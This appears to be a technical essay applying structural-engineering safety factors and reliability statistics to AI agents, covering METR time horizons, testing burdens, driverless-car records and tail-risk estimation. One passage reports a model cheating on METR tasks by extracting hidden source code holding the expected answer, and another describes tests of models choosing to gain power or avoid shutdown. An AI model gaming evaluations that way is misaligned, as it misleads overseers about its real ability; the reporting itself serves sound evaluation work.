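Galambos's steel beam needed a safety factor of 1.67 for a nominal failure probability of 1 in 740. The agent would need a factor of about 66,000 for the same probability because its strength-to-load ratio varies much more. The natural logarithm of that ratio has a standard deviation of 0.17 for the beam and about 3.0 for the agent, based on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. The required factor grows exponentially with this standard deviation.

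For the same reason, a steeper slope would help the company much more than a longer 50% horizon. Doubling h while keeping k the same would raise the 99% horizon from 19 seconds to 38. Doubling k to 1.2 while keeping h at 12 hours would raise it to about 15 minutes. Structural engineers get a similar benefit from more consistent steel.

The company also has to consider its whole mix of jobs. Suppose 90 of every 100 jobs take an expert one minute and the other ten take 70 minutes. The curve predicts a failure rate of about 2% for the short jobs and 20% for the long ones, so the company should expect about 3.8 failures per 100 jobs, with more than half coming from the ten long jobs. A single limit on job length is simple to enforce, but the company could also set a target for the average failure rate and allow a few longer jobs within it.

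### Horizons of other models

The same calculation for other recent models uses the horizons that Metavert copied from METR's data file. The last two columns follow from the logistic formula.

| Model (2025–2026) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope, k | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.77 | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.83 | 81 seconds |
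| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.60 | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.96 | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.75 | 45 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.80 | 3.4 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the second-longest 50% horizon in the table and the shortest 99% horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half as long as Claude's, but its 99% horizon is ten times as long. A company that picked its agent by the headline 50% figure could therefore pick the wrong one for work that needs high reliability.

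The reversal may also be an accident of the data. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the best models having nearly exhausted the benchmark. The suite has few very long tasks, and the times for those are more often guesses. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and these include the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

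Cheating made the next measurement even harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. For the company's purpose, cheating should count as failure, because the agent has only pretended to finish the job.

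METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the working-week figure, so we can't use it in the formula.

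If horizons at every success rate grew at that pace, a 99% horizon of 19 seconds would reach one hour after about 27 months. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. But it has not measured them, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How much the tail depends on the curve

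METR's data constrain the middle of the success curve much better than the end where success is nearly certain. In the March analysis, METR fitted about ten other curves to the same results for Claude Opus 4.6. The reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. These differences grow quickly when a developer extends the curves to 99%.

Some of the alternatives treat a long task as a series of chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. Success then halves with each additional h of task length:

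p = 2^(−t/h)

A Weibull curve lets the risk change as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^c)

If c is 1, this is Ord's model. If c is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. To match the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, c must be about 0.49.

The next table compares these curves with three others. The normal curve is the bell curve that structural engineers use for ln(R/Q). The Cauchy curve, which METR also tried, has much thicker tails. All the curves pass through 50% at 12 hours, and all but Ord's also pass through 80% at 70 minutes.

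| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Normal | 70 minutes | 69 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Logistic (METR) | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Weibull | 70 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Cauchy | 70 minutes | Under a billionth of a second | Under a billionth of a second |

Ord's curve gives the longest horizons at high reliability, but it has no adjustable slope and misses the measured 80% horizon by a factor of more than three. The other four curves all pass through the two measured points but diverge beyond them. The normal curve's horizon is nearly ten times as long as the Weibull curve's at 99% reliability, and about 130 times as long at 99.9%.

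Testing the curves on held-out data does little to settle which one to use. METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions on the omitted family. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this advantage on all but one of 12 measures of accuracy.

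The shared-slope version, back-calculated from METR's published figures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. Its 99% horizon is about two minutes instead of 19 seconds, and two minutes is probably the better estimate, given how the curves performed. A shared slope also keeps the models in the same order at every success rate, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent advantage at 99% disappears.

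The easiest tasks strongly influence the fit. Because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, a few failures on them make the whole curve shallower. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its performance strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The shallow slope in the original fit was therefore partly due to mistakes on easy tasks.

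Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 76 minutes. The logistic formula then gives a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds. The company could rely on that figure only if it knew the true lengths of its own jobs, because estimates as rough as those of METR's experts would reintroduce the noise.

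Structural engineers have the same problem with tails. A beam with a strength of exactly 200 might carry a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. The normal, lognormal and Gumbel distributions can all have that mean and standard deviation. Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for extremes such as the largest wind load in a year.

| Load distribution | Chance that load exceeds 125 | Chance that load exceeds 200 |
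|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Lognormal | 15% | 1 in 610 |
| Gumbel | 14% | 1 in 300 |

An engineer with a few dozen measurements could hardly tell the three apart at 125, yet the failure probability differs by a factor of about 100. For this reason, the National Bureau of Standards preferred to compare designs by reliability index rather than failure probability.

A wrong assumption about the tail changes the required safety factor much less for the beam than for the agent, though. If the load follows a Gumbel distribution, raising the beam's strength from 200 to 291 restores the failure probability of 1 in 32,000. That raises the safety factor from 2.0 to 2.9, which a builder can afford. For the agent, replacing the normal curve with the Weibull curve raises the factor for 99% success from about 630 to 6,000, and no company can make its jobs ten times shorter at will.

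Code committees also use the same distributions for old and new designs, so much of the error cancels when they compare the two. The company could likewise use one curve to compare two agents, but not to promise a customer that 99 jobs in 100 will succeed, because that promise depends on the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

### The failure floor

All of these curves approach 100% success as tasks become very short. But real agents sometimes fail even trivial tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as misreading a file name. If an agent fails one trivial task in 200, its success rate can't exceed 99.5%, however short its tasks are. With this failure floor, no margin on task length can achieve a 99.9% target.

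METR tried a version of its model with such a limit, multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995:

p = 0.995 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The safety factor then becomes:

h/t = (p / (0.995 − p))^(1/k)

As p approaches 0.995, the denominator approaches zero and the required factor becomes infinite. The floor also matters at lower targets. With h at 12 hours and k at 0.6, it raises the factor for 99% success from 2,260 to about 7,200 and cuts the longest job from 19 seconds to six, because half of the permitted failures come from the floor and only half are left for failures that depend on length.

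METR took the figure of 0.995 from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail one trivial task in every 100 to 200. It noted that it had not considered the choice carefully. The floor for a given agent could be higher or lower, and a developer can estimate it directly by running the agent many times on tasks it should never fail.

The failure floor resembles gross errors in buildings, which extra strength mostly doesn't prevent. Engineers rely on inspection to reduce these errors, and the company has a similar remedy.

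### Adding a check to the margin

Suppose an employee reviews each finished job and catches 95% of the failures, which the company then repairs. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, 20 jobs in 100 fail and the reviewer misses one of them. The company can then meet its 99% target with jobs of up to 70 minutes instead of 19 seconds. The review also covers failures from the floor. To reach 99.9% with 70-minute jobs, the reviewer would have to catch 99.5% of the failures.

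This also keeps the company in the part of the curve that METR has measured. The company relies on an 80% success rate, where the alternative curves differ in task length by no more than a factor of about two. It also relies on the reviewer's catch rate, which it can test by planting known mistakes in finished work. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches failures on long jobs as often as on short ones. That may not hold, because a 70-minute job produces more code to read.

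Running the agent again is a weaker check. If attempts were independent, an agent with an 80% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries on 96% of jobs. In METR's data, however, attempts on a given task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be unanimous if attempts were independent, but 83% were. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

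An 80% horizon therefore mostly separates jobs that an agent can do from jobs that it can't, and length is only a rough guide to which are which. A company with recurring jobs can run the agent repeatedly on each kind, assign it the kinds on which it nearly always succeeds, and leave the rest to people. Some of the jobs assigned to the agent may be much longer than the formula would allow. This approach is like testing each beam before use instead of trusting a table of average strengths, and it works only for jobs close to the ones tested.

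### Loads that task length misses

Even on METR's own tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Cutting a job from 30 minutes to 3 may therefore do little to raise the success rate, although the logistic formula predicts that it would nearly quadruple the odds of success. They also see no reason to expect the steady rise to continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

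They propose two checks for any measure of this sort, which would also work for a proposed load. The measure should predict how difficult a task is, and an equal step should mean about the same at different points on the scale. Task length predicts difficulty for METR's software tasks as a whole, but it does worse elsewhere. METR's researchers found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and AI success in understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found that task length predicted little across a broad range of paid work.

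Messiness is another load. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automated tests did.

The loss can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. If Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon shrank by a similar factor on the company's own code, it would fall from 70 minutes to about two. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from a general index of AI capability, and he discusses the objection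 that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The gap is still too wide to ignore, especially compared with the average ratio of 1.06 that Galambos found between laboratory results and theory for steel beams.

An AI system's success rate can vary with the type of work, even within one field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A developer could estimate a separate time horizon for each type of work, much as structural committees set a separate resistance factor for each material.

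No such adjustment is available for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these differ in how much judgment they demand, but nobody has a unit for measuring it. Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar difficulty with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The company can learn from that result that the models fell short, but not by how much.

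Some loads are easy to count, such as the number of jobs, the pages an agent must read or the steps in a procedure. The number of steps can help estimate the chance of success. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, a chain of twenty succeeds only 36% of the time. The number of pages is a less certain measure, because ten pages of contradictory requirements can be harder than a hundred pages of plain text. Other loads, such as ambiguous instructions, unfamiliar software and poor images, can at best be ranked by difficulty.

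A safety factor is a ratio, so it needs a scale on which "twice the load" has a meaning, and a ranking doesn't provide one. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, raises the same doubt about benchmark scores, which may show which of two models is better without showing how many times better it is. If the load can only be ranked, a developer can still sort jobs into groups, measure the failure rate in each, and exclude the groups that miss the target. But the developer can't use tests on moderately ambiguous instructions to calculate how the agent will handle very ambiguous ones.

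## Gathering enough evidence for a small failure probability

A safety factor on task length depends on the success curve that the developer assumes, especially at high success rates. The developer can avoid this dependence by giving the system many representative tasks and counting its failures. But the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure probability.

### The rule of three

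Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, and the results of different tasks are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without any failure is (1 − p)^n. Even a fairly unreliable agent can have a clean run, but the chance falls as p or n rises. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

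n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in 300 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5% of 300-task tests would end without a failure.

Suppose a company's failure budget limits its file-clearing agent to a 1 in 40,000 chance of deleting the wrong file. If the limit applies to each task, the company needs about 120,000 trials with no wrong deletions. It can also plan to tolerate a few failures if it chooses the number before testing starts.

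| Failures during the test | 95% upper bound on p | Trials needed for 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 120,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 190,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 252,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 310,000 |

A test plan that allows no failures often rejects good systems. An agent with a true failure probability of 1 in 120,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 120,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

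The limit could instead apply to a whole deployment of 10,000 tasks, which is ten days' work for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day. The limit per task is then 1 in 400 million, and the company needs about 1.2 billion clean trials. At that rate, one agent would take about four months to complete 120,000 trials and about 3,300 years to complete 1.2 billion.

The company can run many copies of the agent at once, but someone has to check the results. At one minute per result, checking 120,000 trials takes 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Checking 1.2 billion trials takes about 10,000 working years. Software can check results faster, but if it misses half of the failures, a run with no detected failures supports a bound of only 6/n.

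The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. If the company runs 1,200 different tasks 100 times each, it has 120,000 results, but repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the results count as only 1,200 independent trials and support a bound of 1 in 400 on the failure probability. Testing on simulated drives adds another source of error. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that simulation can severely underestimate risk when it differs from the real environment.

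### Limits on testing very reliable software

Aircraft engineers dealt with these numbers decades ago. Their limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

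In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software met the requirement would take three times as long, and no copy could fail during the test.

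They also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

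Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. When its average time between failures was 289 units, testers had spent 22 times that long finding and fixing bugs. When the average reached 1,054 units, they had spent 70 times the new average. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

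Their best-known result concerns software that has not failed at all. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the chance that software with t₀ hours of clean operation will run for another t hours without failing:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The observer can be 95% sure of only about the next 53 hours.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the billion-to-one target takes about 1.3 years of testing. They set this case aside because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second. Many AI agents are closer to the exception. A company that uses an agent for one important decision a week could test the agent on thousands of such decisions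 overnight, if the company had enough realistic cases and a reliable way to grade the agent's decisions.

### The driverless-car record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

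Stronger claims require much more driving. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. By the same formula, a 50% reduction would take about 1.1 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

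Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. By September 2026 its successor, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance could not plausibly produce so large a difference. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction for serious crashes.

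An independent study in July 2026 also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception.

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, too few to measure a modest improvement. The 275-million-mile threshold assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles each quarter. At that pace, Waymo would reach 1.1 billion miles in about four years and 11 billion in more than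 fifty.

The comparison also depends on the human baseline, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) notes that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has no occupant to injure, so injuries per mile could fall even if the cars crashed as often as human drivers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the reductions were larger for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

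Crash counts may also vary more than independent events would. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test drivers in California had to take over from driverless systems between 2017 and 2019. The variance in Waymo's counts was about twice what a simple random model predicts, and in Pony AI's about three times, although it was close to the prediction for Cruise and Zoox. When the variance doubles, a company needs about twice as many miles for the same precision.

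Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after regulators had let it onto the roads. Kalra and Paddock had expected this and recommended pilot programmes, along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. A company could introduce its file-clearing agent in a similar way, with staff confirming every deletion for the first 120,000 tasks so that mistakes during the trial would do little harm.

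### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the developer knew before testing. Bayesian inference, which updates an earlier belief in light of new data, can include that knowledge, but a developer can get a favourable answer by choosing a favourable belief. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger because the developer states only one or two prior beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

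Suppose a developer has confidence c that the agent's failure probability is at most 1 in 400,000, ten times better than the limit of 1 in 40,000. In the worst case consistent with that statement, a good agent fails exactly once in 400,000 tasks and a bad one fails just over once in 40,000. A bad agent at that rate is the hardest kind to detect. After n clean trials, the confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least:

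c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

Here g is 1/400,000 and L is 1/40,000. The next table shows how many clean trials bring this confidence to 95%.

| Confidence before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 131,000 |
| 80% | 69,000 |
| 90% | 33,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

A developer who starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is at most a tenth of the limit needs about a quarter as many trials as the rule of three requires, but one who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more than the rule requires. For the limit of 1 in 400 million, starting at 90% would require about 330 million trials. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software. If engineers want a typical time to failure of a million hours but test for only 1,000 hours, they essentially have to believe before testing that the software will last that long.

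The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, and a developer's record with earlier systems is an obvious source. If all n previous systems met the target, and the developer assumes nothing else about its success rate, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes give 10/11, or about 91%. This estimate holds only if the developer has shown that all nine met the stricter target and the new system is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

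### Importance sampling and subset simulation

Engineers who want to know how often a roof will collapse could simulate a million ordinary winters and see no collapses. With importance sampling, they simulate mostly severe winters and correct for how rare those winters really are. If the simulation produces record snow 1,000 times too often, each collapse in such a winter counts as one thousandth of a collapse.

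Testing only the kind of request that causes failures can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one file request in 1,000 involves two folders with nearly identical names, and the agent makes mistakes only on those requests. An overall limit of 1 in 40,000 then allows it to fail on one in 40 of them, which the company can check with about 120 failure-free trials instead of 120,000. But the company has to be right about how common such requests are and where the agent fails. If the agent also makes mistakes on ordinary requests, for a reason nobody has thought of, the company will not discover this from the 120 trials.

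Pan and colleagues recommend a related method, accelerated testing, in which testers inject errors, corrupt an agent's memory or make its tools fail. These tests show how the agent handles such faults, but a developer can use them to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use only by also knowing how often each kind of fault occurs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to language models' answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and collected 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random attempts.

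To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They collected answers from the unsafe version, and a separate model judged which were harmful. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

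Estimated probability = (1/n) × Σ (p_original / p_unsafe), summed over the harmful answers

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000.

The estimates generally agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two kinds of non-adversarial failure, flattering the user and inventing facts, although the researchers tested each on only 20 questions. They could not check estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

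The saving applies to repeated answers to one question, so a developer still needs to test many different questions. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

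The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial system. It also depends on the judge recognising harmful answers. The tests covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions would be harder to assess.

Subset simulation, a method from structural reliability, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse, engineers first find the load-to-strength ratio that the worst 10% of simulated cases exceed. They generate new cases similar to those, find the worst 10% again, and continue until they reach collapse. Four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 cases per step, the calculation takes about 4,000 simulations. The same number of ordinary simulations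 would probably contain no collapse.

To use subset simulation on an AI agent, a developer needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the probability the agent assigned to choosing the wrong folder. The method works poorly if failures occur without near misses. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often fails this way because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under gradually increasing stress.

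### Extreme value forecasts

Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the heaviest load a bridge will carry in 75 years from a much shorter record. The theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict a model's behavior over many more queries than they had tested.

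For each query, they estimated the probability p of an undesirable response. They converted this probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They then fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of a bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is the chance for the worst query, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who saw only the first 1,000 queries might think the model was safe.

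The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of a particular harmful answer to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| Result for the worst query | Extreme value method | Log-normal curve fitted to all scores |
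|---|---|---|
| Average error | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error is large because some forecasts of very small probabilities were badly wrong. A developer could allow for this by requiring the forecast to be well below the limit, but a tenfold margin would still sometimes be too small.

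The method gave better results for ordinary use. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model to jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an undesirable choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. The model may act differently in a real job than its answers suggest.

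The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries in the test can change the result. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for query counts up to about 1,000 times the number they had tested, far fewer than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

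### Dividing a claim between safeguards

A company can also meet a strict limit by combining two weaker safeguards. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong file at most once in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer misses at most one mistake in 40. If their errors are independent, a wrong deletion gets through at most once in 40,000 tasks. To establish each limit with 95% confidence, the agent must complete about 3,000 trials without choosing a wrong file, and the reviewer must catch all of about 120 planted mistakes. Confidence in the combined limit is somewhat lower than 95%, because either of the two limits could be wrong.

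Aircraft engineers hoped to apply this reasoning to software by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Experiments showed that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

The agent's real mistakes will probably involve folders that also confuse people, so the reviewer may miss some of these mistakes. If the reviewer misses one in four, a wrong deletion gets through once in 4,000 tasks. The company should therefore test the reviewer on mistakes the agent has actually made.

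### Systematic faults and random inputs

Some safety engineers object to giving software a failure probability at all. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware fails at random as it wears out or suffers damage, but software fails because of its design. The same input in the same conditions triggers the same fault every time, and only a change to the design removes it. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and says that doing so will not uncover the design problems that make software fail.

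Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect, but reply that its inputs arrive at random. Even if an agent always confuses folders with similar names, nobody knows which requests will involve them, so the mistakes occur at a rate that a company can estimate. The randomness in a language model's word choice is a second source of variation.

This reply makes the failure rate depend on both the agent and its users. If another company uses similar folder names ten times as often, the same agent will make ten times as many mistakes there. The estimated rate therefore applies only within the range of operating conditions where the company measured it.

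Khlaaf's other point still stands, because a failure rate does not identify the fault. A company that finds three wrong deletions in 120,000 tasks should investigate each one as well as calculate a bound. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way.

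### Evidence after an update

Koopman warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the roads could invalidate earlier driving experience. Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over years of development. Using those miles as evidence about today's cars means assuming that newer software is at least as safe as the old.

If a company counted only trials of the current version, frequent updates would keep it from showing that failures are very rare. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day and is updated every week completes 7,000 tasks per version. Even if it makes no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of only about 1 in 2,300.

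Small updates can be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. A beam that is 1% thinner is only slightly weaker, but a one-line change to an agent's instructions could make it delete the wrong folder every time.

Some evidence from earlier versions can still carry over. If it justifies 90% confidence that the new version's failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the company needs about 33,000 new trials without a failure instead of 120,000. It should lower that confidence after a major change, such as replacing the underlying model. Test results for backups and access controls remain useful if the update did not affect them.

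The company can also replay old requests. Suppose it runs 120,000 recorded requests with known correct outcomes through the new version. If the new version takes the same action as before on 99% of them, staff need to check only the other 1,200. However, an agent that varies between runs might act differently next time.

Records of what users ask for can remain useful after the model is replaced, because they describe the load on the agent, not its strength. But they still go out of date. If an update makes the agent noticeably better, employees may start giving it harder jobs, and the old requests will no longer represent its work.

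## Writing calibrated margins into a safety case

After testing, a developer must still decide how far a system should stay from its limit and justify that distance to the safety case's reviewers. Structural codes specify this distance through load and resistance factors. The closest equivalent for AI is a requirement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

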